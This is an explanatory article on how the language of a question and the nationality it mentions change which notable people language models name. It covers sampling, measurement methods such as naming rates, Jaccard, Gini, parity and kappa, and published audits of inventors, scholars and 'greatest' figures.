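# How Language and Nationality Change Which Notable People Language Models Name

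## What it means for a language model to know or recommend a person

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them who invented a device, who the greatest poet was, whom a teenager might look up to, or which scholar to write to. The names in the answers depend partly on the language of the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues found in *Same question, different history* (2026) that models name the Russian physicist Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio much more often when asked in Russian than in other languages.

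An exemplary individual, such as Popov in this answer, is a real person whom a model presents as great, influential, a role model, the author of an achievement or a leading expert. "Who invented the radio?" looks like a question of fact, "Who is the greatest physicist?" asks for an opinion, and a request for machine-learning researchers to read is a practical one, but in each case the model must choose only a few names. Drawing on earlier research on heroes and celebrities, Goethals and Rhue (2024) argue in *One world, one opinion?* that celebrated figures matter because they convey a society's values in a form that is easy to pass on and show people which behaviour to copy. Their own experiment examined what models answer but did not test how the answers affect readers.

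### How a model arrives at a name

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody enters a table of inventors by hand. After training, the model uses the question and whatever it has already written in reply to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A name like "Alexander Popov" takes several picks.

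The model usually picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, a process called sampling. For example, if the probabilities for "Who is the greatest physicist?" were 60% for Einstein, 30% for Newton and 10% for everyone else, about three in ten users would get Newton, even with the model working normally.

Translating a question changes the model's input even when the meaning stays the same. It is unclear how much this should matter, because a model does not store its knowledge separately for each language. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it produced the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same internal components for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model answered in the language of the question. The proportion of components shared between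 languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. If models shared everything in this way, they would name Popov equally often in every language. They don't, and one possible reason is that the amount of training text varies greatly between languages. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so a result about "small" and "large" is limited evidence about how models name inventors.

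### Why one answer proves little

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random pick favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, but the output can still vary between runs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. When the engineers fixed the order,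 all 1,000 texts came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics processors matter too, especially for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps in which a small early difference can grow.

Temperature 0 has a second, probably more serious drawback for comparing languages: it shows only the model's most likely answer. If Einstein leads Newton 51% to 49% in English but trails 49% to 51% in Hindi, a two-point shift changes the answer, whereas a drop from 90% to 55% for Einstein leaves it the same.

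Researchers ask the same question several times and calculate each person's naming rate, the share of answers in which that person appears. Guey and colleagues asked each model each question five times, as did Goethals and Rhue. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), a study of which papers and scholars models suggest, repeated each request three times, at 11 am, 4 pm and 9 pm Beijing time, in case the time of day affected the answers.

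Five answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model names a person. Someone with a true naming rate of 30% will be missing from all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Someone who appears in all five could still have a true rate of only 55%, which would produce that result about one time in twenty. A single question in a single language is therefore weak evidence, and the published comparisons are stronger because they pool many questions and several models.

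When answers are pooled, each repeat of a question adds less than a new question would, because answers to the same question resemble each other. For *Who Gets Named* (2026), Żatuchin, who works at a company called Rankfor.AI, collected 2,400 answers to 120 questions, 20 per question, about which estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker to use. The correlation between answers to the same question was 0.258. The standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.258, or about 5.9, which leaves the equivalent of 407 independent answers.

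### Recognising, recalling, describing and recommending

The phrase "the model knows who she is" can refer to four abilities. Recognition means connecting a given name to the right facts, or picking the name from a list. Recall means producing the name in reply to a question that does not contain it. A model can also describe the person accurately, and it can recommend her as someone to admire, read or contact. These terms describe behaviour, whether or not anything in the model resembles human memory.

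A language model can recognize a person's name but fail to recall it when the name is the answer to a question. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the parents of 1,000 celebrities. Given the child, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Because OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, the researchers also tested Llama models without that kind of training and found the same asymmetry.

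"The Reversal Curse" argues that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". This matters for notable people because a biography typically gives the name before the achievement, while answering "Who invented the radio?" requires recalling the name from the achievement.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and the gap has narrowed but not closed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as present in a model if the model could usually complete it when given the passage that led up to it in the original text. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions correctly, two that followed the direction of the source text and two that reversed it. The strongest models contained 95–98% of the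 facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they did not write out their reasoning first. On open-ended questions, GPT-5 scored 74% when the question reversed the direction of the source text and 82.9% when it followed it. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder for models.

In that study, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the rare ones. When a model leaves a minor inventor out of an answer, it may well have the relevant fact and fail to recall it. When models reasoned in writing before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, so the same model may name different people depending on whether it reasons first.

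A model that answers yes to "Did Popov invent the radio?" could also answer yes about his rival, so its answer is poor evidence of whom it would name unaided. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that eight open models trained on made-up facts could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the models were retrained with a changed answer, they gave the new answer on their own but still confirmed both the old one and the new one. This is only a loose parallel, because those facts had one right answer at a time, unlike a disputed invention.

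A language model can recognize a person's name without being able to describe the person accurately. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about a person, and that an internal signal for familiar names turns this default off. The signal can activate even when Claude recognizes the name but knows nothing else about the person, and Claude then makes up an answer. The researchers induced this error deliberately by activating the signal for an unknown "Michael Batkin", and Claude answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

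Recommending adds a judgement about who deserves the place. That judgement can be checked only against other people's opinions, because there is no correct answer. Recommending also usually involves the other abilities. One request in *Who Gets Recommended?* was for 50 scholars in a field, each with one of their best-known works, with the instruction that "all of them must be real". A scholar could be missing from such a list because the model failed to recall them or because it ranked them low, and the list alone doesn't show which. A model can also mention someone without recommending them, as when it credits Marconi with the radio and adds that Russians credit Popov. Guey and colleagues claim only that models bring a name forward.

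### Language, nationality and location

A question can point towards a country in at least three ways. Take "Who is a good role model?" as the starting point, and Mexico as the country:

- "¿Quién es un buen modelo a seguir?" changes the prompt language, the language in which the user writes the question.
- "Who is a good Mexican role model?" adds a nationality cue, a word that names a nationality.
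- "I live in Mexico. Who is a good role model?" adds a location cue, a statement of where the user is.

The nationality cue changes the request, since an answer with no Mexicans in it would be wrong. The location cue only gives some information about the user, who may be happy with someone from elsewhere, such as Marie Curie. Prompt language is the weakest cue of the three, because Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries and many people in Mexico write to chatbots in English.

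A model's answer can change when a question mentions a country, even if asking in that country's language doesn't change it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there. For their main tests, they wrote each question in English and in a second language, with and without a sentence of the form "I live in X", to separate the effect of the language from that of the stated country. An experimenter who translates a question into Mandarin and adds the word "Chinese" at the same time cannot separate the two effects.

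Some studies also combine these cues. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) asked "Who is a {nationality} role model?" for 222 nationalities in both English and Mandarin, so a question in Mandarin might ask for a Libyan. *Navigating the political compass* (2025), a study of political bias, varied the language and gave the model itself a nationality to play. Giving the model a nationality is different from asking it about one, and the results do not carry over to users who merely mention where they live.

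### When a difference does harm

Representational harm comes from portraying a group badly or leaving it out. It differs from denying a group a resource, as a program does when it wrongly refuses loans to immigrants. A model whose lists of great scientists never include anyone from Africa does representational harm, even if no one loses money as a result. Living scholars left off such lists may also lose resources, such as invitations and citations.

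A difference between languages is not in itself a harm, and whether it is a fault depends on the question. Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, so a model that names someone else in Hindi is wrong. "Who is the greatest poet?" has no single correct answer, and someone who asks in Urdu may be better served by poets who wrote in Urdu, whom they can read in the original. Questions about disputed credit for an invention fall in between. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov, but they are concerned that the user isn't told the answer would have been different in another language. Someone who opens a Russian schoolbook knows which country it comes from, but a chatbot looks the same in every language, so a user who speaks only one has little reason to suspect that others are given a different inventor.

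A model that named the same three physicists in every language would leave out the same people every time, so consistency alone is not a remedy. For a disputed invention, it seems more useful to check whether the answer mentions the rival claimants, because a user who sees both names, in either order, can look up the dispute.

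## How differences between lists of names are measured

To compare the people a model names in different languages, researchers audit the model. They write a question, translate it, ask the model each version many times, extract the names from the answers, and decide which names belong to the same person. Some also classify the answers, for example by whether they mention a rival claimant. They then calculate how the lists differ, and a mistake at any earlier step can look like an effect of language.

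### Asking the same question in two languages

Translation can change a question's meaning. In "Who is the greatest physicist?", the English noun is gender-neutral, but the usual German version, "Wer ist der größte Physiker?", uses a masculine noun. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tested which words a German model uses to refer back to people in a text and found a strong bias toward masculine ones, whatever form the text used. Gender-inclusive forms made feminine and neutral words more likely. The experiment didn't involve asking for names, but it suggests that a question in German could produce more men's names for grammatical reasons unrelated to whom Germans admire.

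Differences in wording between translated prompts are easy to overlook. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models in English, German and Spanish to recommend scholars, and they describe the three prompts as equivalent. However, the German prompt refers to the scholars with the masculine singular pronoun "der", even when it asks for ten of them, while the English prompt uses "who", which marks neither gender nor number.

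Studies differ in how they check translations. Goethals and Rhue had GPT-4o translate their questions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used a model but had native speakers review the result. Guey and colleagues checked the grammar of all 1,380 of their questions, then kept the wording fixed. A grammatical translation can still change a question's meaning, and a mistranslation affects every repeat equally, so asking more often doesn't help, but trying several wordings does. If two Hindi wordings produce lists that differ as much as the Hindi and English lists do, language is probably not the cause.

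Models usually answer in the language of the question. In Guey and colleagues' data, the two languages matched 99.2% of the time. Their experiment therefore can't show whether asking in Russian or answering in Russian makes Popov more prominent. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would separate the two effects.

### Answers that go missing

Guey and colleagues capped most answers at 1,500 tokens. GLM-5.1, a Chinese reasoning model, used so many of these tokens on its intermediate steps that only about 23% of its answers were complete, compared with about 95% when those steps were turned off. A cut-off answer loses the names that would have come last, which are often the lesser-known ones. Since the same sentence takes more tokens in some scripts than in others, a fixed cap can also cut off answers sooner in one language than in another.

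Refusals and garbled output cause a similar problem. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues could use 86% of their 928,800 responses, and some of the models with the most accurate lists seldom produced a usable one. These models probably looked accurate because only the easier requests yielded usable lists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in an earlier study also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, gave 22 models up to three attempts at each request for physicists and kept the first usable list. Retrying recovers more data, but most users would not retry as often. If a model refuses more often in one language, its naming rates in that language describe only the requests it accepted, so an audit should report the share of unusable responses for each language separately.

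### Matching names to people

Goethals and Rhue had GPT-4o translate each answer back into English, used the program spaCy to pick out personal names, and merged different spellings by hand. A program like this counts everyone an answer mentions. In "Alan Turing, who studied under Alonzo Church", it counts Church even if the answer names only Turing as the greatest computer scientist. The translating model may also turn an obscure name into a more familiar one.

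If researchers know in advance which people a model might name, they can use a checklist. Guey and colleagues listed the recognised claimants to each invention and had a model mark which of them each answer named, in any script. No checklist exists for an open request such as "ten sociologists in Canada", so researchers have to look the names up in a database.

Both studies of scholars match names with the Jaro–Winkler score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many letters two names share in roughly the same order, with a bonus if they begin the same way. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compare full names and parts of names in nine ways and accept a match if at least five scores are high enough. If several physicists share the name, they still count the recommendation as real. Their method would therefore almost certainly accept an invented physicist called Wei Wang but reject one with a rare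 name, which makes models look more accurate for countries where many people share names.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues require every word of a name to match closely. They strip accents first, so Müller becomes Muller, although Germans often write Mueller. In one of their two databases, they compare only surnames with the same first two letters, so Chebyshev and Tchebycheff, two spellings of one Russian mathematician's name, would never be compared. In the other, they choose the most cited scholar when several have exactly the same name, so scholars with common names look more eminent than they are. Requests that mentioned Japan returned unusually prominent scholars, and the researchers suspect that merged records of people with the same romanised name may be part of the reason.

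A hand check of the matching covered only 38 recommendations. About 95% of the matches were right, and the matching found about 95% of the scholars who existed. But it recognised only half of the correct research fields and a third of the correct affiliations, so a low score for either may reflect errors in the matching more than errors by the model.

### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that researchers use to classify the answers of other models. To test judges, researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, or with Fleiss' kappa when there are more than two raters:

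kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judge models the same material in up to 25 languages and treated each language as a separate rater. The average kappa was about 0.3, and agreement was particularly poor for languages with little training text. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than grades from 1 to 5.

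That 0.3 is not as bad as it sounds, because when almost all verdicts are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". On one set of questions GPT-3.5 gave that verdict 98% of the time, yet its kappa was 0.14. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it accepted only 66% of them, which makes it a poor judge of summaries. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

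Guey and colleagues' results show the same quirk. Their two judges agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an answer named a particular person, with a kappa of 0.95. On erasure, where an answer presents one claimant as settled fact and names no rival, they agreed 97% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.60. The kappa for erasure ranged from 0.42 in English to 0.72 in Hindi, although raw agreement was 96–98% in every language. It was higher in Hindi because erasure was more common there, not because the judges were better at Hindi.

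Two judges can also make the same mistake. Both might recognise "Попов" in a Russian answer more reliably than its Hindi or Korean spelling, which would create a false in-language advantage. Guey and colleagues reply that the advantage also appears for people whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet, and say these people's names are identical in every language. But the name of Meucci, the Italian claimant to the telephone, normally appears in a different script in Russian, Hindi, Korean and Chinese answers. Comparing Italian with only the other Latin-alphabet languages would be a cleaner test. The judges' near-perfect agreement makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but no human has checked a sample.

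Classifying people is harder than spotting their names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label more than 12,000 figures, including whether the political ones were democratic or authoritarian. Two people reviewed 100 of the labels and found them plausible, and other judge models agreed with Gemini at a kappa of about 0.80. Reviewing existing labels is a less strict test than having people label the figures from scratch. Gemini had also translated the questions and was one of the eight models tested, so its faults could affect the results at three points.

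This level of checking is fairly common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models across several languages or in languages with little training text. Most used a single judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several.

### Naming rates and odds

Once the names are clean, researchers divide the number of answers that name a person by the number of all answers to get the naming rate. The in-language advantage is the difference between two naming rates, in percentage points:

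in-language advantage = rate in the associated language − rate in all other prompt languages

In a hypothetical example, a model answers one question 100 times in language A and 100 times in language B, and names only two people, P and Q, across all 200 answers. Q's associated language is A.

| Person | Answers in A that name the person | Answers in B that name the person | Difference | Odds ratio |
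|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 98 | 97 | 1 point | 1.5 |
| Q | 80 | 40 | 40 points | 6 |

Q has an in-language advantage of 40 points. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true figure is probably between 28 and 52. P's measured difference is one point, but the true difference could easily be anywhere from −3 to +5.

The last column uses odds, the number of answers that name the person divided by the number that don't. Where p and q are the naming rates in the two languages:

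odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

Q's odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4 in A and 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 in B, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 0.67 = 6. Q appears only twice as often in A's answers as in B's (80% versus 40%), so the ratio does not mean that Q is "six times as likely" to be named.

A person named in 97% of lists in one language can gain at most three percentage points in another. A small difference for a famous person is therefore weak evidence that language doesn't matter to how the model ranks them. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, but they exaggerate differences near 100%. A rise from 97% to 99% roughly triples the odds, though hardly any user would notice it. It is best to publish both the percentage-point difference and the odds ratio, along with the rates themselves.

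The advantage also depends on which language the researchers assign to a person. Guey and colleagues use the language of the nation mainly identified with the person's claim. They assign English to Nikola Tesla, who was of Serbian origin, because his claim to the radio is identified with the United States. If they had assigned him Serbian, which was not one of their twelve languages, he would have dropped out of the calculation.

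### Overlap, novelty and concentration

Other measures describe whole lists instead of individuals. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of people in both sets ÷ number of people in either set

Pooling the answers before comparing them discards how often each name appears. In the example, both languages produce the set {P, Q}, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, the highest possible score, even though Q appears twice as often in A.

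Comparing individual answers keeps some of that information. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer names P. On average, two random answers in A then overlap by 0.84, two in B by 0.76, and one from each language by 0.72. Answers to the same question vary even within one language, so the overlap between languages has to be judged against the overlap within each.

Novelty measures how unusual the names are. Goethals and Rhue use this formula, where p(i) is the share of all answers that name person i and n is the number of names in the set under study:

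novelty = (1 ÷ n) × Σ −log₂ p(i)

A person named in half of all answers contributes 1 to novelty, a person named in a quarter contributes 2, and each further halving adds 1. In the example, P appears in 97.5% of all answers and contributes 0.04, while Q appears in 60% and contributes 0.74. Averaged over every mention, novelty is 0.35 in A and 0.24 in B. Novelty therefore reflects a difference between A and B, but it doesn't show which people account for it. It is also very sensitive to errors in matching names. A misspelling that occurs in one answer out of 750 contributes about 9.6, as much as a real poet mentioned equally rarely.

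The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how far a few people take most of the mentions. With x(i) as the number of mentions of person i, n as the number of people and μ as the average number of mentions:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |x(i) − x(j)| ÷ (2n²μ)

A Gini coefficient of zero means that everyone is mentioned equally often, and values near 1 mean that one person gets almost all the mentions. The example has 195 mentions of P and 120 of Q, which gives 150 ÷ 1,260, or about 0.12. This is low, but it doesn't measure differences between the languages because the calculation combines their mentions. Calculated separately, the coefficient is 0.05 for A and 0.21 for B, which shows only that mentions are less equal in B. Two languages that each favour a different national hero to the same degree would have the same coefficient.

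The Gini also depends heavily on the rarely named people at the tail of the list. Adding ten people with a single mention each to the example raises it from 0.12 to 0.82, although P and Q are as dominant as before. Ten invented names or uncorrected typing errors would have the same effect. A high Gini is therefore poor evidence of a superstar effect unless it is reported with the naming rates of the people at the top.

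### Comparing a list with a population

Studies of fairness often group people by country, gender or ethnicity. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over such groups. With p(f) as the share of the list in group f, and F as the number of groups:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(f) log p(f) ÷ log F

A list split equally between two groups has an entropy of 1, and one drawn from a single group has an entropy of 0. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88 whichever group has the 70%, so entropy doesn't show whether Americans or Indians dominate a list.

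Parity measures how closely a list resembles a reference population, in which q(f) is the share of group f:

parity = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(f) − q(f)|

A list that perfectly matches the population it is compared with has a parity of 1. Suppose 70% of the scholars on a list come from one country, which has 30% of the field's scholars and 5% of the world's people. Compared with the field's scholars, the list over-represents the country by 40 percentage points and has a parity of 0.60. Compared with the world's people, the same list over-represents it by 65 points and has a parity of 0.35.

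Which figure to use depends on the question. A student looking for a supervisor can only choose from people who work in the field, so the 40-point gap is the right measure of what the model adds to existing inequality. A gap of zero would still leave that inequality in place. Comparing with world population makes more sense for a question like "Who is a good role model?", for which almost anyone is eligible, or for asking whose achievements become visible at all. But in the example, 25 of the 65 points existed before anyone consulted a model, so it would be unfair to blame the model for them.

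"All scholars in the field" can also be the wrong comparison group. Espín-Noboa and Méndez ask for the most influential physicists and compare the lists with every author in the journals of the American Physical Society, most of whom have published little. A list that correctly named the most influential physicists would therefore score badly on parity by citations. Leading physicists are a better comparison group for such a request, though using them would hide any bias in who gets cited. The choice of database matters too, and this one leaves out physicists who don't publish in the society's journals. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues use 6.7 million scholars from the database Semantic Scholar, but the publication statistics stop in 2019, which is a drawback when the request is for junior professors.

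Both studies of scholars infer gender and ethnicity from names, so assigning people to groups is also uncertain. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues had two people independently guess the ethnicity of 100 scholars from their names, and the two agreed on only 64. Small gaps between ethnic groups are therefore very weak evidence of real differences.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that longer lists score higher on parity for purely arithmetical reasons. A list of one name, for example, can't be 30% from one country. If scholars were drawn at random from the field in the example, each with an equal chance, lists of one name would have an average parity of 0.58 and lists of ten names 0.89. A model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the average for random lists of the same length.

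For questions of opinion, researchers could instead compare a model's answers with those of local people. They would ask a sample of people in each country the same question and use the share who name each person as the reference. In the invented example, if 80% of people who speak A and 40% of those who speak B would name Q, the model's 40-point gap would match a real difference between the two groups. If the true figures were 95% and 5%, the model would be understating the difference.

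Goethals and Rhue note that earlier research has compared models with opinion surveys, but their own study has no such benchmark. Surveys are expensive, and a language like Spanish would need one for each of many countries. It also isn't obvious that a model should match public opinion. That may be reasonable for naming the greatest poet, but much less so for naming the inventor of something disputed, since people mostly repeat what they learned at school. It would be useless for finding an expert in topology.

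### How much of the difference is due to language

When an audit varies many things at once, such as the language, the country, the field and the model, researchers want to know how much each one matters. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues use omega squared, an estimate of the share of the variation in a score that one factor accounts for:

ω² = [SS(factor) − df(factor) × MS(residual)] ÷ [SS(total) + MS(residual)]

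SS(total) is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average score, and SS(factor) is the part of that sum associated with the factor. A factor's degrees of freedom, df, are its number of options minus one, so 42 for 43 models and 2 for three languages. MS(residual) is the unexplained variation divided by the remaining degrees of freedom.

The simpler measure, eta squared, is SS(factor) ÷ SS(total). It overstates the effect of factors with many options, because 43 models will differ somewhat by chance alone. Omega squared subtracts the variation expected by chance. With 1,000 answers, an eta squared of 10% for the choice of model would correspond to an omega squared of about 6%, if nothing else explained any of the variation. With the roughly 800,000 usable answers in this study, the correction makes almost no difference.

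A more serious limitation is that omega squared depends on which options the researchers included. English, German and Spanish are all European languages with plenty of training text, and adding Hindi or Swahili could raise the share of variation due to language. It also depends on which score the researchers analyze. If a model recommended ten Germans in German and ten Mexicans in Spanish, both lists would get the same low diversity score, so language would account for none of the variation in diversity even though the lists had no one in common.

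## The greatest person in each field, asked in ten languages

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, researchers were asking whether it gave everyone the same, mostly American, names. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, asked three OpenAI models in English and several other languages to list ten items in categories such as celebrities, heroes, songs, films and mountains. They used Wikipedia to count how many of the ten belonged to a culture where the prompt language is spoken, so American, British and Canadian celebrities all counted as local in English.

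Local celebrities out of ten:

| Model | English | Korean | Chinese | Russian | French, German, Italian, Japanese, Indonesian, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 in each |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 in each |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 in each |

The oldest model, text-davinci-003, named ten Koreans in its Korean list, including the figure skater Kim Yuna. ChatGPT's Korean list had nine Americans and the British actor Emma Watson. GPT-4's French list had eight Americans and nobody from France. The zero for GPT-4's German list is a mistake, because the list includes Angela Merkel, but correcting it would hardly change the overall results.

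Because each figure in the table comes from a single list, Wang and colleagues repeated the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 three times. In languages other than English, ChatGPT's lists included about 0.4 local celebrities on average, and GPT-4's about 0.2.

Across all eight categories, the average score outside English was 3.1 for text-davinci-003, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for GPT-4, so the newer models' answers were less local. ChatGPT's low score describes only its default answers, however, because its average rose from 1.4 to 9.9 when the researchers put "In the culture of" and the name of the language in front of the question. Asking it to consider the culture associated with the language of the question, without naming the language, didn't help.

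A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because a Korean asked for ten celebrities might well include Elon Musk. Wang and colleagues didn't ask any Koreans, but it seems unlikely that many would name ten foreigners.

### Who is the greatest?

Goethals and Rhue asked for one outstanding person instead of ten famous ones. They used the question "Who is the {adjective} {profession}?" with five adjectives (greatest, most influential, most important, most famous and most impactful) and fifteen professions, some as vague as "leader" and "person". They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Arabic. They ran each combination five times, which produced 11,250 answers, or 750 per profession. The answers included 2,412 different people.

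The table shows ten of the fifteen professions. The last column is an estimate based on the published counts and the average number of names per answer.

| Profession | Most named | Share of answers | Different people named | Top ten's share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Adam Smith | 96.3% | 85 | 92% |
| Physicist | Albert Einstein | 87.3% | 97 | 85% |
| Computer scientist | Alan Turing | 96.4% | 119 | 81% |
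| Composer | Mozart | 86.5% | 208 | 79% |
| Chemist | Marie Curie | 67.9% | 174 | 78% |
| Philosopher | Plato | 92.7% | 152 | 76% |
| Mathematician | Isaac Newton | 84.5% | 237 | 71% |
| Political figure | Gandhi | 71.2% | 333 | 64% |
| Writer | Shakespeare | 87.9% | 365 | 60% |
| Poet | Shakespeare, Homer | 75.3% each | 384 | 60% |

A few people get most of the mentions, whatever the language or model, a pattern Goethals and Rhue call the superstar effect. The term comes from research on markets such as video sales, where a handful of titles sell very well and thousands hardly sell at all. In each of the fifteen professions, at least one person appears in more than two-thirds of the answers. Women hold only six of the 150 places in the top-ten lists, and Marie Curie holds three of those six, on the lists for chemists, physicists and medical researchers.

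Each language accounts for 75 of a profession's 750 answers, which limits how much the most dominant names can depend on language. Turing is missing from only 27 answers. Even if all 27 were in the same language, models would still have named him 64% of the time in that language. Gandhi, named in 71.2% of answers, could vary far more by language, because the 216 answers without him could include every answer in two languages and most of the answers in another.

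Newton was the most named mathematician and Shakespeare the most named writer in all ten languages. Political figures varied more. Gandhi came first in six languages, Mao Zedong in Chinese and Russian, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Only Mao in Chinese and Gandhi in Hindi are clearly local heroes. Mandela, for example, has no special tie to Pakistan or Bangladesh. Perhaps Gandhi didn't come first in Urdu because it is the national language of Pakistan, but the experiment can't show this.

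Some poets are popular across languages, even though they might look like local choices. Li Bai, an eighth-century Chinese poet, appears in 144 answers. Only 75 answers about poets were in Chinese, so at least 69 of the 144 were in other languages. By the same arithmetic, at least 155 of the 230 answers that name Rabindranath Tagore, who wrote mainly in Bengali, were in other languages. The models seem to have a world canon of poets that includes a few Asian names and comes up in almost every language.

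### Science, poetry and politics

Goethals and Rhue expected more agreement in science than in art or politics because Newton's laws are the same everywhere, while poems and political reputations are tied to particular places. Their results broadly fit this expectation, with models naming 97 different physicists, compared with 384 poets and 333 political figures.

Part of that gap comes from the length of the answers. On average, an answer about physicists contains 4.3 names and one about poets 6.3, and a longer list has more room for lesser-known people. Comparing professions with lists of similar length gives a less tidy picture:

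- Answers about mathematicians (5.7 names on average) and composers (5.4) are about equally long, yet models named more mathematicians than composers, 237 against 208.
- Answers about philosophers (6.8 names) are slightly longer than answers about writers (6.4), yet models named 152 philosophers and 365 writers.

On this evidence, the answers for composers are as consistent across languages as those for scientists, and the answers for philosophers are more consistent than those for mathematicians. The answers for poets and writers vary more, probably because literature, unlike music, depends on language. Few people read Tagore in Portuguese, for example.

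The study's novelty scores, which rise with the rarity of the names, follow a similar pattern. Poets score 3.0 and economists 1.3, but chemists (2.34) are almost level with political figures (2.38). If models picked at random from the same 384 poets in every language, the novelty score would be high even though language had no effect. A high score therefore doesn't by itself support Goethals and Rhue's interpretation that changing the language brings up new names.

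The Gini coefficient is even less useful for telling the professions apart. It is between 0.85 and 0.89 for all fifteen, although the ten most named economists receive 92% of the mentions in their profession and the ten most named poets receive only 60% in theirs.

### Do related languages produce similar names?

Goethals and Rhue also tested whether languages with similar vocabularies produce similar names. For each language, they counted how often every person appeared, then compared two languages by cosine similarity. With a(i) and b(i) as the number of mentions of person i in each language:

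similarity = Σ a(i) b(i) ÷ [√Σ a(i)² × √Σ b(i)²]

A similarity of 1 means that a model names the same people in the same proportions in both languages, and 0 means that it names no one in both. The researchers ranked the 45 pairs of languages by this measure and by how many similar words the two languages share, according to a published database. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 for Llama, 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for Claude, so the models tended to give more similar answers in languages with more similar vocabularies. Answers in Spanish, for example, would be expected to match those in Portuguese more than those in Chinese.

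These correlations are moderate. Squaring them suggests that similarity of vocabulary accounts for between 16% and 28% of the differences in rank. The reported p-values, all 0.006 or lower, overstate the strength of the evidence because the standard test treats the 45 language pairs as independent. Each language appears in nine pairs, so an unusual result in Urdu alone would affect all nine of its pairs.

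It is also unclear what the vocabulary represents. Goethals and Rhue use it as a proxy for culture, but the European languages in the study also share much of their history and probably have more training text than Bengali or Urdu. Comparing Hindi and Urdu would be revealing because their speakers can largely understand each other in conversation but write in different scripts and mostly live in different countries. The published results don't report that pair separately.

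Goethals and Rhue suggest that answers in related languages agree on the rarely named people. Cosine similarity is a poor way to show this because the most frequent names dominate it. Suppose the answers in each of two languages name Shakespeare 90 times and a local poet 20 times, but the local poets are different. The cosine similarity is 8,100 ÷ 8,500, or 0.95, even though Shakespeare is the only name the two languages share.

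### How much of the agreement is real?

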